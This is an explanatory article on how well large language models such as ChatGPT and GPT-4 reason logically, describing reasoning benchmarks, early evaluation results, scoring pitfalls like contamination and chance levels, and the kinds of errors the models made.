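# How well large language models reason logically: what tests from ChatGPT and GPT-4 onward have found

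## What is formal logical reasoning, and how is a language model tested on it?

Formal logical reasoning means working out what must be true if certain other statements are true, using only the form of the statements. Logicians have studied it since Aristotle, and computer programs have done parts of it since the 1950s by following mechanical rules. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, learned from text rather than being programmed with rules of inference. By 2020 researchers were testing how well earlier, smaller language models reason logically, and they went on to test ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and the stronger GPT-4, released in March 2023. Their tests have included law-school entrance questions, puzzles, computer-generated logic problems, and formal proofs.

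### Valid arguments and countermodels

An argument has premises, the statements it starts from, and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true, whatever the subject, and the premises are then said to entail the conclusion. Nonsense words make validity easier to see, because readers have no opinions about them. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) uses words from Lewis Carroll, as in this valid argument: all raths are uffish; Zindle is a rath; therefore Zindle is uffish.

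Swapping the second premise and the conclusion gives an invalid argument: all raths are uffish; Zindle is uffish; therefore Zindle is a rath. We can prove it is invalid with a countermodel, an imagined situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. One countermodel has just two objects, 0 and 1. Both are uffish, only 0 is a rath, and "Zindle" is the name of 1. Both premises are true because everything is uffish, but the conclusion is false because Zindle is not a rath.

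A single countermodel shows that an argument is invalid. Showing that an argument is valid requires a proof, which rules out countermodels of every size. Logicians usually write both arguments in first-order logic, the standard formal language with names, properties, relations, "not", "and", "or", "if", "all" and "some". If F means "is a rath", G means "is uffish" and a names Zindle, the valid argument goes from ∀x(Fx → Gx) and Fa to Ga, and the invalid one goes from ∀x(Fx → Gx) and Ga to Fa. Once a problem is in this form, a program called a solver can often decide whether a statement follows from others or can be true together with them. Rabern and colleagues use only formulas with at most two variables because these can always be decided mechanically.

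"Follows from" has a looser meaning in everyday use than in logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) illustrate the difference in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", and the same inference would hold with any other adjectives. "Tom is thin" guarantees that Tom is not overweight only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. And someone who hears that some students managed to pass an exam will assume that others failed, although the sentence would still be true if everybody had passed. A model that draws this last conclusion in a logic test is marked wrong, even though most people would read the sentence the same way.

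### Deduction, induction and abduction

Deduction is reasoning by valid argument. Induction infers a general rule from observed cases, and abduction infers the most likely explanation for an observation. The survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates induction with swans (all those seen so far are white, so all swans are white) and abduction with rain (the street has wet spots, so it rained recently). In both induction and abduction, the conclusion can be false even when the premises are true.

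Arkoudas and Batzoglou think the distinction between deductive and inductive reasoning is less clear than textbooks suggest. They argue that many supposedly inductive arguments become deductive once their unstated assumptions are added, and that the doubt then lies in those assumptions. That may be right as philosophy, but the distinction still matters for scoring a test. A solver can confirm the answer to a deductive question, while the "most plausible explanation" depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the question. Many tests of "logical reasoning" mix the two kinds of question.

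### What a language model does when it answers

A language model computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a text. It adds one of these to the text and repeats the computation. If the text ends with a question about Zindle, the model may continue with "yes" or "no", and the procedure doesn't require it to work through the premises first.

In an answer-only test, the model must answer immediately. In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester gets the model to write out intermediate steps, usually by putting worked examples into the prompt. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) gives a short example that solves 6/3 − 1 by first working out that 6/3 is 2, then that 2 − 1 is 1. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next step.

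A reasoning model does this without prompting because its developers have trained it, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that reach a good result), to write a long chain of thought before answering. Arkoudas and Batzoglou count OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 line among these models, along with DeepSeek's R1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus, and Google's Gemini. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o1 produced nearly ten times as much reasoning text as other models on a set of logic puzzles, and kept it hidden from the user. Scores from an answer-only test and from a reasoning model are therefore hard to compare, even on identical questions.

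### Exam questions

The quickest way to get a logic test is to reuse one that people already take. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 questions from the GMAT and LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools, and from practice exams. One question is about places where headlights are optional in good visibility. Drivers there who always use them have fewer collisions, yet making headlights compulsory at all times does not reduce collisions overall. The test-taker must choose the option that explains this. The correct answer is that only very careful drivers switch their headlights on when the law does not require it.

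The question is a good one, but it tests abduction, and the passage does not entail the answer. Yu and colleagues sorted their test questions into 17 types. Only 4.6% of the questions asked what follows logically from a set of premises, while 11.7% asked for a flaw in an argument and 11.3% asked for something that would weaken one.

*LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) contains 8,678 questions from China's civil service examination, translated into English. In one of them, David supervises Jack, Jack supervises Mark, and David earns more than Jack. It follows that someone supervises a person who earns less than they do, but not that Jack earns more than Mark, which is one of the wrong options. *LogiQA* describes its question types as deductive, but *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) classifies it under "mixed forms", along with ReClor.

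Exam questions are written by experts in ordinary prose, but they reveal little about how a model arrives at an answer. Yu and colleagues trained several small language models of the time on ReClor's answer options alone, with the passage and the question removed. The models still got about 42% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the wording of the options gave part of the answer away. The test items or their answers may also appear in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, because these questions came from public websites and books, where developers also find training text.

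### Puzzles with many constraints

Until August 2024 the LSAT also had a section of "logic games", in which, as *Lost in the Logic* (2024) describes it, candidates work out from a set of facts and rules what could or must be true. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *AR-LSAT*, assembled 2,046 of these questions from exams held between 1991 and 2016. In one game seven directors, A to G, each sit on committee X or committee Y, under five rules:

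- If A is on X, B is on Y.
- If C is on X, D and E are on Y.
- F and G sit on different committees.
- So do A and E.
- If G is on X, B is on X.

In one question, D and F are on X, and the task is to pick which of five options could be true. The correct option is that C and E are both on Y. C must be on Y, because putting it on X would force D onto Y. With E on Y, A goes to X and B to Y, while G must be on Y because F is on X. This arrangement breaks no rules, and one permitted arrangement is enough to show that a statement could be true. A statement that must be true has to hold in every permitted arrangement, which is entailment again. Each type makes up roughly a quarter of the test questions.

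*From LSAT* (2021) classes most of these games as constraint satisfaction problems, in which the solver must find an assignment that breaks no rule. A program can generate any number of such problems, which is how Lin and colleagues built ZebraLogic. In their sample puzzle, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in three houses in a row, one man to a house. Each has a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). Arnold does not live in house 1. Eric drinks milk and Arnold drinks water. The photographer is not in house 1, and the milk drinker is not in house 2. The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker.

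That last clue means that someone is to the left of the milk, so the milk cannot be in house 1. It is not in house 2 either, so Eric lives in house 3 and the cook lives in house 2. Arnold must then live in house 2, so Peter lives in house 1 and drinks tea. The photographer cannot live in house 1 and the cook lives in house 2, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

A grid with N houses and M attributes can be filled in (N!)^M ways, which is 216 here and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six houses and six attributes. To make a puzzle, the program fills a grid at random, lists the clues that are true of it, and removes clues as long as a solver confirms that only one solution remains. The researcher can therefore control the puzzle's size and trust the answer key. Failures are harder to interpret, since a model may interpret every clue correctly and still make a mistake during a long search.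 Successes are also ambiguous, because a model could follow a memorised procedure or write a program when a puzzle has a simple algorithmic solution. Arkoudas and Batzoglou exclude such puzzles from their own tests for this reason.

### Problems generated from rules

Other generators produce chains of inference. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, the best-known early set. A program generates a random theory of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules in formal notation, derives everything that follows from it, chooses questions, and translates the theory and questions into English with templates. In one item, Bob is big and round, big people are rough, and all rough people are green. The question is whether Bob is green. The answer is yes, and it takes two steps to reach, first from big to rough and then from rough to green.

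The program records the number of steps as the item's reasoning depth, so researchers can train a model on short chains and test it on longer ones. This is an out-of-distribution test, meaning that the test items are unlike those in training. A small language model trained on chains of up to two steps scored 98.8% at depth two and 37.2% at depth five. Training up to depth three raised the depth-five score to 97.6%. Clark and colleagues claimed only that the model's answers matched those of a formal reasoner, and left open whether this amounts to "reasoning".

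RuleTaker treats any statement that can't be proved from the given facts and rules as false, which matters when comparing scores. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. In Bob's world, another rule makes people kind if they are young and round. We aren't told whether Bob is young, so we can't prove that he is kind, and the answer key marks the statement "false". Under the ordinary definition of validity, the premises leave the question undecided. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) added a version with "unknown" as a third answer.

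Templates also limit the variety of language in a test. Schoelkopf and colleagues counted 101 different words and 48 sentence structures in RuleTaker. For FOLIO, they had people write 1,430 problems and pair every sentence with a formula so that an inference engine could check the answers. One problem lists six kinds of wild turkey, states that Tom is a wild turkey, and rules out five of the kinds. It is therefore true that Tom is the sixth kind, an Ocellated wild turkey. It is unknown whether Joey is a wild turkey, because no premise mentions Joey.

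FOLIO was written by people and contains their mistakes. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues had two reviewers check FOLIO's validation set. The reviewers found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the entries and wrong answer labels in 8.4%, so a model that made no errors would score about 92% against the original labels. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports annotation errors in the training set as well. Worked solutions written by people also contain errors. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examines 39 steps from such solutions that failed a formal check against their premises, and attributes 21 to bad reasoning by the writers and 7 to errors in the dataset.

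A model may also be able to answer FOLIO problems from general knowledge. Saparov and He addressed this in PrOntoQA, a generated dataset whose problems come in three versions: one agrees with the real world, one contradicts it, and one is about invented creatures. A model that does well only on the first version is probably relying on what it already knows.

### Proofs checked by machine

All the tests described so far can give full marks for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. PrOntoQA was an early attempt to check the reasoning itself. In its sample problem, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, and carnivores are not herbivorous, and the model must decide whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. The expected chain of thought includes the step "Fae is a carnivore". Because the English comes from a simple grammar, a program can translate each sentence the model writes back into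 logic and check whether it follows. Another premise is that carnivores are mammals, so "Fae is a mammal" is a valid step, although it does not lead to the answer. "Every carnivore is a cat" is an invalid step because it does not follow from the premises.

A system can score much higher on answers than on proofs. In the ProofWriter experiments, an earlier system, PRover, answered 99.3% of the five-step questions correctly but gave a fully correct proof for only 65.1%. ProofWriter answered the same percentage correctly and gave a fully correct proof for 86.4%.

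ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, replaces English with a formal language small enough to explain in a short prompt. Models write, check and repair proofs in this language, and a program looks for the first real error, ignoring minor notation mistakes. Models can't succeed by guessing and get little help from world knowledge, but they also aren't tested on finding the logic in ordinary prose. Most of the tasks use only propositional logic, which has "not", "and", "or" and "if" but no "all" or "some", so a good score doesn't show that a model can do everything FOLIO tests.

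### How to read a score

Tests usually measure accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing.

| Test | Built by | Form of the answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | Clark and colleagues | true or false | 50% |
| PrOntoQA | Saparov and He | true or false | 50% |
| FOLIO | Schoelkopf and colleagues | true, false or unknown | 33.3% |
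| LogiQA | Liu and colleagues | one of four options | 25% |
| ReClor | Yu and colleagues | one of four options | 25% |
| AR-LSAT | Zhong and colleagues | one of five options | 20% |
| ZebraLogic, three houses and three attributes | Lin and colleagues | the whole grid | 0.5% (1 in 216) |

A model can beat chance by always giving the most common answer. In FOLIO's test set that answer is "True", and always giving it would score 38.5%. Scores also depend on the unit being counted. ZebraLogic's main figure counts a puzzle as solved only if every cell is right, so it is lower than the percentage of individual cells filled in correctly.

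A human baseline is the score people get on the same items as the model, and it depends heavily on who takes the test. On FOLIO, computer-science students who knew first-order logic scored 95.98%, while high-school and community-college students scored 61.82%.

Consistency is separate from accuracy. Liu and colleagues' survey calls a model consistent if its answers stay the same when the input changes to a logically equivalent one, for instance from "if A then B" to "not A, or B". Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right in each wording. If it misses a different 20 each time, 40 of its answers have changed, even though its accuracy is 80% both times. A model that always answers "true" is perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Arkoudas and Batzoglou apply the same idea across tasks and find that models often write a faulty step in a proof,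 then reject the same step when it is presented alone.

Finally, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that strong models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite scores of 87.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 91% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH 500, a set of competition problems graded by final answer. But on one of the researchers' own proof-writing tasks, the same two models scored 35% and 94%.

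## What did the first studies of ChatGPT and GPT-4 find?

OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and by 7 April researchers in China had released a study of how well it reasoned logically. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with ChatGPT on eleven datasets. GPT-4 did far better than ChatGPT on well-known exam questions, but both models did worse on newer questions and on logic games. The researchers concluded that the models struggle with unfamiliar material. The scores are useful, but this conclusion is less certain because other figures in the paper fit different explanations.

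### The multiple-choice results

Five of the datasets were multiple-choice. Two were the English and Chinese versions of LogiQA 2.0, an enlarged edition of LogiQA. Liu and colleagues took the 500 development questions from ReClor because the answers to its test questions are not public. They also used 230 logic-game questions from AR-LSAT. They built the fifth set themselves from 1,354 questions in Chinese civil service exams from 2022 onwards, to test the models on questions they were unlikely to have seen before.

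The model was told to read the passage and reply with the letter of one of four options. Each prompt also included one solved example to show the reply format. The main scores therefore come from something close to an answer-only test.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) RoBERTa-base, a much smaller language model from 2019, on each dataset's training questions. They also give an average and a best score for "human testees", but don't say who these people were or how many there were. The figures below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

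| Test set | Questions | Chance | RoBERTa | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0, English | 1,572 | 25 | 48.76 | 52.37 | 72.25 | 86 |
| LogiQA 2.0, Chinese | 1,594 | 25 | 35.64 | 53.18 | 70.56 | 88 |
| ReClor | 500 | 25 | 55.01 | 57.38 | 87.20 | 63 |
| AR-LSAT | 230 | 20 | 23.14 | 20.42 | 33.48 | 56 |
| Newer LogiQA items | 1,354 | 25 | 33.22 | 38.44 | 58.49 | 83 |

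ChatGPT barely beat the small fine-tuned model on the English exam questions. GPT-4 scored about 20 points higher than ChatGPT on LogiQA 2.0 and 30 points higher on ReClor. It was 24 points above the human average on ReClor but 14 points below it on LogiQA 2.0.

### Did the models fail because the questions were unfamiliar?

Liu and colleagues classed AR-LSAT and the newer LogiQA items as out-of-distribution data and attributed the low scores on both to difficulty with "new and unfamiliar data", although the two cases are quite different.

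They call AR-LSAT a new dataset. It was released in 2022, but its questions come from exams held between 1991 and 2016, so they had existed for years when OpenAI trained GPT-4. If older questions were easier for models, AR-LSAT should have been one of the easier datasets.

A more likely explanation is the task itself. A logic game requires a search through possible arrangements, as in the seven-directors example of the previous section, and the prompt asked for a letter straight away. *Lost in the Logic* reports that its researcher needed about five minutes per question to solve 20 questions from such games by hand, drawing out the deductions. RoBERTa's score also supports this explanation. It got only 23.14%, even though it had trained on AR-LSAT's own training questions and so was familiar with the format. On 230 questions with five options, pure guessing scores between about 15% and 25%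 about 95% of the time. RoBERTa and ChatGPT both fall inside that range, while GPT-4's 33.48% is clearly above it.

The prompt may also have been flawed. The only multiple-choice instruction printed in the paper offers four options, A to D, but AR-LSAT questions have five. If Liu and colleagues used that instruction unchanged, a model that followed it would miss every question whose answer was E, however well it reasoned. Random guessing among the four options would still be right 20% of the time.

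The newer LogiQA items are a better test of unfamiliarity, since they come from the same kind of exam as the older ones. GPT-4 scored 13.8 points lower on them, and ChatGPT 13.9 points lower. RoBERTa fell by 15.5 points. Leaked answers are an obvious possible reason for the GPT-4 and ChatGPT drops, but RoBERTa's is hard to explain that way, because the model dates from 2019 and the first English version of LogiQA came out in 2020. The newer questions must have been harder even for a model that had never seen the old test set, perhaps because of their topics, style or mix of question types.

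This doesn't rule out contamination in GPT-4, because three equal falls can have different causes. RoBERTa's may come from patterns it learned from the older training questions that no longer helped in 2022. The human average fell by only three points, from 86 to 83, which suggests that people did not find the newer questions much harder. That is the best evidence for Liu and colleagues' interpretation, though they do not describe the human sample it is based on.

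Although the models' scores fell by equal numbers of points, the stronger models kept more of their margin above the 25% expected from guessing. On the newer items, RoBERTa kept about a third of that margin, ChatGPT about half, and GPT-4 about 70%.

So the newer items show that scores on LogiQA 2.0 overstate how well all three systems would do on the next year's exam, but not that ChatGPT and GPT-4 depend unusually heavily on familiar questions. "Out-of-distribution" has a clear meaning for RoBERTa, whose training questions are known. The label is looser for GPT-4, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it built the training data and outsiders cannot say which questions lie outside it. Liu and colleagues' 2025 survey still repeats the original reading that ChatGPT and GPT-4 struggle with out-of-distribution tasks.

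### Entailment, contradiction or neither

The other six datasets test natural language inference. Each item has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must classify the premise as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it, or doing neither ("neutral"). Guessing among the three labels scores 33.3%.

| Test set | Items | RoBERTa | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTRoL (longer passages) | 805 | 48.76 | 58.45 | 56.40 | 87 |
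| ConjNLI ("and", "or", "nor") | 623 | 38.94 | 47.03 | 72.71 | 89 |
| HELP (monotonicity) | 35,891 | 39.47 | 42.13 | 46.01 | 81 |
| MED (monotonicity) | 5,382 | 46.83 | 55.02 | 89.42 | 91 |
| TaxiNLI (mixed) | 10,071 | 49.91 | 57.30 | 60.08 | 97 |
| MNLI (general) | 9,815 | 90.02 | 55.40 | 64.08 | 98 |

HELP and MED both test monotonicity, which is how replacing a word with a more general or more specific one affects what a sentence entails. "Some poodles bark" entails "some dogs bark", but "no" reverses the direction, so "no dogs bark" entails "no poodles bark". GPT-4 scored 89.42% on MED, almost the human average, but only 46.01% on HELP. A model with no understanding of monotonicity could hardly have done so well on MED, so the low HELP score probably reflects something else about that set, such as its wording or its labels. The sample HELP premise in the paper is ungrammatical ("neither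 parents had ever been to Boston"), and people also did worse on HELP than on any of the other five sets. Liu and colleagues don't explain the gap.

ChatGPT's low scores on both sets fit better with other evidence. *ChatGPT and Simple Linguistic Inferences* (2023) tested it on small sets written by experts, including monotonicity items, without giving it solved examples, and found moderate to low accuracy. ChatGPT could explain the linguistic concepts when asked directly but often failed to apply them.

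Some of the answer keys are also imprecise. In one TaxiNLI item, a speaker tells someone that they are right but that the jury may or may not see it that way. The hypothesis is that the speaker thinks the jury would pick up on it. The keyed answer is "contradiction", although both statements could be true. The instruction to the models defined a contradiction as a hypothesis that is "logically false" given the premise, so a model that followed it literally would answer "neutral" and be marked wrong. Only 36.2% of ConTRoL's items fall under logical reasoning.

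Liu and colleagues also report that GPT-4 did not consistently answer with the labels it was instructed to use. They suspect that it followed this instruction less well than the one for multiple-choice questions. Part of the gap between the two kinds of test may therefore come from formatting.

The fine-tuned RoBERTa baseline also has problems. It scored 90.02% on MNLI but 49.91% on TaxiNLI, which consists of MNLI items to which annotators added categories. Harder logic is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap, since TaxiNLI is a subset of MNLI and humans average almost the same on both. A difference in how the researchers trained the baseline seems more probable. The claim that ChatGPT and GPT-4 beat fine-tuning on most of these datasets depends on this baseline.

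### Hand-typed questions and small samples

The GPT-4 figures above come from a revised version of the paper. For the first version, Liu and colleagues had no programmatic access to GPT-4, so they typed questions into the chat window by hand, between 85 and 112 from each dataset. The two sets of results differ a good deal:

| Test set | GPT-4, by hand | GPT-4, full set |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0, English | 75.26 (73 of 97) | 72.25 |
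| LogiQA 2.0, Chinese | 51.76 (44 of 85) | 70.56 |
| ReClor | 92.00 (92 of 100) | 87.20 |
| AR-LSAT | 18.27 (19 of 104) | 33.48 |
| Newer LogiQA items | 48.21 (54 of 112) | 58.49 |
| MED | 75.79 (72 of 95) | 89.42 |
| TaxiNLI | 75.47 (80 of 106) | 60.08 |

The first version noted a noticeable drop in GPT-4's performance from English to Chinese, but the drop almost disappeared in the full run. A gap of 19 points is larger than chance would normally produce with 85 questions, so the chat window, the prompt or the choice of questions must also have affected the result. GPT-4's often-quoted "below chance" score on AR-LSAT comes from the hand-typed sample.

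The revised paper also reports two small experiments on prompting. In one, Liu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for 112 of the newer LogiQA items. GPT-4 wrote longer explanations and got 61 right, up from 54. Chain-of-thought prompting may well have helped, but chance often produces a difference of seven answers out of 112. The paper gives only the totals, and the comparison would be sharper if it also reported how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong.

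The other experiment tested whether GPT-4 improves over a conversation. GPT-4 answered 20 newer LogiQA items in a single chat and then each of them in a fresh chat, without feedback on its answers. It got 9 right in the single chat and 5 in the fresh ones. On 20 ConTRoL items, it got 13 and 7 right. Neither result is convincing alone, but the combined scores of 22 and 12 out of 40 are suggestive enough to justify a larger test.

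The paper's text and tables also disagree in places. ChatGPT's score on LogiQA 2.0 is 52.37% in the table and 53.37% in the text, and its HELP score appears as both 42.13% and 42.31%. These look like typing errors. More seriously, ChatGPT's score on the newer LogiQA items is below RoBERTa's in the text but five points above it in the table. The paper lists 2,064 questions for AR-LSAT, while Zhong and colleagues counted 2,046. RoBERTa also has the same score, 48.76%, on LogiQA 2.0 and ConTRoL. This could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. RoBERTa's 15.5-point fall is measured from that score, so a mistake could change the size of the fall.

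### Two other early evaluations

ChatGPT already had a reputation as a patchy reasoner before GPT-4 came out. In February 2023, Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues gave it 30 questions from each of many datasets and checked the answers by hand (*A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*). It averaged 63.41% over ten kinds of reasoning, and they called it an unreliable reasoner. It got 30 out of 30 on analogies between strings of letters and 26 on choosing the most plausible explanation, but only 8 on questions that require combining two facts from different passages.

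Their best-known finding is that ChatGPT was better at deduction than at induction. The main evidence is two sets of very simple problems from a collection called bAbI. In one deductive problem, sheep are afraid of mice, Winona is a sheep, and ChatGPT had to work out what Winona is afraid of. It got 19 of 30 such problems right. In one inductive problem, Bernhard and Brian are swans, Brian is yellow, and ChatGPT had to work out Bernhard's colour (the expected answer is yellow). It got none of 30 such problems right, and mostly replied that the information did not specify the colour.

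That reply is correct by the standard of valid argument, since nothing about Brian entails anything about Bernhard. When Bang and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for "a reasonable inference" by inductive reasoning, and added that the most recent fact was the correct one, the inductive score rose from 0 to 20. A similar change raised the deductive score from 19 to 28. They describe ChatGPT as a "lazy reasoner". At least for the inductive problems, the first score seems to reflect how strictly ChatGPT took the question, so the second is a better guide to what it could do. The gap between deduction and induction shrank but did not vanish, and it appeared again on two harder datasets, where ChatGPT scored 28 of 30 on deductive science questions and 13 of 30 on inductive problems about family relationships in stories.

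In a third, larger study, *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on fifteen datasets. ChatGPT answered whole test sets or samples of 1,000 questions, while the other two answered 100 from each dataset. With no solved examples in the prompt, ChatGPT scored 58.8% on ReClor and 54.6% on LogiQA 2.0. Both scores are within about two points of those Liu and colleagues found with a different prompt, so ChatGPT's level on these two exams is well established.

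The results did not agree on simpler material. ChatGPT scored 38.4% on 1,000 deductive bAbI problems, whereas Bang and colleagues had found 19 out of 30 correct (63%) before they changed the prompt. On RuleTaker's true-or-false questions it scored 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing, although small models trained on RuleTaker score almost 100%. Part of the reason may be RuleTaker's closed-world assumption, which treats any statement that can't be proved as false. Fine-tuned models learn this from thousands of answers, but ChatGPT had not had that training and may have judged some unproved statements undecided.

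Xu and colleagues also list the best result any specialised system had achieved on each dataset. For ReClor it was 75%, well above both ChatGPT's score and the RoBERTa baseline of 55.01%, which ChatGPT had narrowly beaten. Whether ChatGPT beat fine-tuned models in 2023 therefore depended on which model it was compared with. *GPTEval* (2023), a survey of early assessments, describes a study in which ChatGPT trailed fine-tuned systems on most tasks but not on logical reasoning.

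Unlike the other researchers, Xu and colleagues graded explanations as well as answers. On the original LogiQA, ChatGPT chose the right option for 40.25% of questions, but did so with a correct and complete explanation for only 25.96% of all questions. For text-davinci-003 the figures were 41% and 5%. Of the faulty explanations from all three models, 44.47% started from an irrelevant or unhelpful angle, 36.2% started well but went wrong on the way, and 19.33% listed facts and an answer without any reasoning. Solved examples in the prompt did not reliably help. ChatGPT scored 58.8% on ReClor with no examples, 56% with one and 58.8% with three.

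### GPT-4 and the law-school exam

OpenAI's own results looked much better. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's score on a simulated LSAT as 163, around the 88th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored 149, around the 40th. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 got only a third of the LSAT's logic games right. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) went further, concluding from 21 problems that the model was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

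The exam and benchmark results can both be accurate, because logic games were only part of the LSAT. It also had questions about short arguments, like those in ReClor. Suppose 23 of an exam's 100 questions are games, and a model gets 33% of those and 87% of the rest right, as GPT-4 did on AR-LSAT and ReClor respectively. It would answer about 75 questions correctly, close to the 76 out of 100 that OpenAI reports. OpenAI gives no breakdown by section, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a model can score well overall while doing poorly on one section.

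The prompts differed too. OpenAI's prompt included several solved questions with explanations, and GPT-4 wrote its own explanation before its answer was extracted. Liu and colleagues asked only for the letter of the answer. Writing out steps could help a great deal on a question that takes a person five minutes, so GPT-4 may have done better on the games in OpenAI's version than assumed in the illustration.

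A percentile compares a model with the people who took the exam, whereas accuracy is the share of questions it answered correctly, so accuracy alone doesn't show how a model compares with people. GPT-4's 87.2% on ReClor is far above the human average that Liu and colleagues report for that test, while its 72.25% on LogiQA 2.0 is well below the human average on that test. Percentiles also change quickly near the top. When OpenAI recalculated the LSAT result using only questions it had not found in the training data, accuracy rose from 76% to 83.61%, and the estimated percentile rose from 88 to 97.

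OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for three random 50-character pieces of each exam question and found matches for 39 of the 100 LSAT questions. GPT-4 got 64.1% of those 39 right, a lower share than on the other 61, though it should have done better on them if it had simply memorised the answers. OpenAI therefore reported the overall score, which was lower than the score without the matched questions, and argued that contamination had little effect on GPT-4's exam results. The LSAT result is evidence against plain memorisation. It is weaker evidence about contamination in general, because the search would miss reworded questions and the 39 may have been harder to begin with.

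Exam scores are also a weaker guide to wider ability for a machine than for a person. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* makes this point about the result OpenAI publicised most, a score in the top tenth on the US bar exam. There are reasons to doubt that the exam is a good proxy for legal competence, for people as well as for AI systems. Similarly, an LSAT percentile ranks GPT-4 among law school applicants on one set of questions, but it doesn't show which kinds of inference the model can make.

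### The same datasets since 2023

GPT-4's scores on the older exam sets have held up. In a 2024 update, Xu and colleagues added GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude (Claude 3 in their text, Claude 3.5 in their table). Depending on the prompt, the two models scored 85% to 90% on ReClor and 74% to 82% on LogiQA 2.0. GPT-4's best LogiQA 2.0 score was ten points higher than in 2023, this time with a prompt that also asked for an explanation. Explicitly asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score only from 81% to 82% on LogiQA 2.0 and lowered it from 88% to 85% on ReClor.

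RuleTaker remained surprisingly hard for models that had not been trained on it. GPT-4 scored 59% or 67%, and Claude scored 61% or 64%. On FOLIO, Claude reached 84%. Because some of FOLIO's labels are wrong, even a perfect reasoner would score only about 92%, which left little room to tell strong models apart.

All of these scores come from models that predate the reasoning models of 2026, and the datasets are also dated. Liu and colleagues published their newer LogiQA items online in 2023, so any model trained since then may have been trained on them. The LSAT no longer has logic games, so new official exams won't supply more questions for AR-LSAT. In 2026 researchers are building replacements, such as LogicSkills and ProofGrid, that depend less on old exams.

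## What mistakes did these models make?

The early scores measure how often ChatGPT and GPT-4 went wrong, but not where their reasoning failed. To find out, some researchers read the models' working line by line, and others tested one rule of inference at a time. The errors they found fall into roughly seven kinds: invalid rules, mishandled negation, confusion over "all" and "some", unstated assumptions, overlooked premises, remembered facts used in place of the premises, and valid steps that don't help reach the conclusion.

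### How researchers looked for errors

*Lost in the Logic*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis by Saumya Malik, examines the models' mistakes most closely. Malik gave five models 413 logic-game questions from 18 published LSATs. GPT-4 did best, but it scored only 30% with a plain prompt and 33% when asked to think step by step. Adding a worked example lowered its score to 28%. Writing out the steps helped little, so OpenAI's more elaborate prompt is less likely to have greatly improved GPT-4's score on the logic games in OpenAI's own LSAT test.

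Malik then solved 20 of the questions by hand and checked GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's solutions line by line. All 20 came from games that sort people or things into two groups, like the game about directors and committees described earlier. GPT-4 did better on these games than on the others, so the sample isn't biased against it.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated the search for mistakes in *LogicAsker*. In one of their examples, either it is raining or Tom will play football, and if it rains, the floor will be wet. The floor is dry, so Tom will play football. A model that gets this wrong may have failed to infer that it isn't raining, or inferred that but failed to conclude that Tom will play football. To test such steps separately, they listed 34 basic logical rules, added versions with "all" and "some" to make 208, and generated 25 yes-or-no questions for each. Six models, including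 GPT-4, ChatGPT and the newer GPT-4o, scored between 78% and 98% on the 5,200 questions.

Wan and colleagues then wrote 250 new questions for each model on its ten weakest rules, and accuracy fell to between 10% and 71%. The failure rates of 29% to 90% in the paper's abstract come from this second round, so they cover only each model's weakest rules. Guessing would score 50%, so a score of 10% suggests a consistent mistake. That mistake may be a habit of answering "yes", since most of the models did worst at recognising fallacies, where the right answer is "no". The program only searched the replies for words like "yes" and "no", so the scores show which rules the models struggled with but not how they went wrong.

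*LogicBench* (Parmar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) also tested single rules, but prompted the models to write out their reasoning. Its 25 inference patterns include some from non-monotonic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion (we assume a bird can fly until we learn it is a penguin). GPT-4, ChatGPT, Gemini and others did poorly, especially on complex problems and on negation.

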